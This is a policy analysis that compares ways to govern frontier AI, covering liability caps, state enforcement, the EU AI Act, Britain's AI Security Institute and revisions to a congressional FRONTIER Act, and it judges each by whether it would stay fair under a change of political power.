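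Lawsuits give a company a reason to prevent harm only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so a $500 million repair is worth making. But if the company can pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $100 million, and it saves money by leaving the flaw alone. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, but no insurer could cover this one. Liability works much better for ordinary harms, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

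Victims may also struggle to show which model caused the harm. Several companies' models may have the same ability, so a hospital might never learn which one a hacker used.

Liability does well on the change-of-power test because people of any party can sue companies of any party. State attorneys general complicate this, because most are elected and one could choose to pursue only companies friendly to the other party. Democrats won that office from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and three other states in November, and the FRONTIER Act would let participating state attorneys general seek penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. But the company would get a court hearing before paying anything, whereas a company waiting for permission loses sales from the first day.

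The business group Leadership Now Project has a roadmap, summarized by Lau and colleagues, that asks for government authority to halt catastrophically risky models in addition to liability rules and mandatory incident reporting.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a published threshold. The European Commission can demand information, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue and order a model off the market, and companies can challenge it in the EU's courts. American officials, who don't control these rules, call European enforcement against American technology companies protectionist. Most of the companies above the threshold are American, so even a neutral rule would mostly affect them. A better test of neutrality is whether the Commission makes the same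 demands of the French company Mistral.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but cannot block their release. A minister who disliked a company could do little with it beyond publishing an unflattering report, which other testers could then dispute. The institute is still part of a government department, and in 2025 ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and took bias and freedom of speech out of its work. It also relies on companies to give it access to their models. Britons and Americans of any party could probably accept such a body even with their opponents in government, but it could not stop a dangerous launch.

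### The new majority in Congress

Trahan began to change the FRONTIER Act after her party won control. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covered. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws that this provision targeted. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

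She may always have preferred this version and lacked the votes for it. Democrats also have more to gain from strong state laws now, since they will hold 30 governorships, six more than before. But a bill without Republican sponsors would probably need Trump's signature, and he has tried repeatedly to block state AI laws.

Congressional committees can investigate without passing a law. From January, Democratic chairs can subpoena the secret framework for reviewing AI models, which Protect Democracy is seeking in court but has not yet obtained. The incoming chairs have said they plan to investigate subjects including AI companies, Nvidia's chip sales, the Federal Communications Commission and Elon Musk's businesses.

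Congress has no published criteria for choosing whom to investigate, and courts seldom block its investigations. A committee chair could call Musk to testify about the safety of his models and never call the head of a company whose staff gave money to Democrats. Republicans could then fairly ask for the same comparison that Anthropic's defenders asked for in June. A subpoena for Nvidia would be easier to defend, because Republicans have also criticized how the administration handled the company's chip sales to China.
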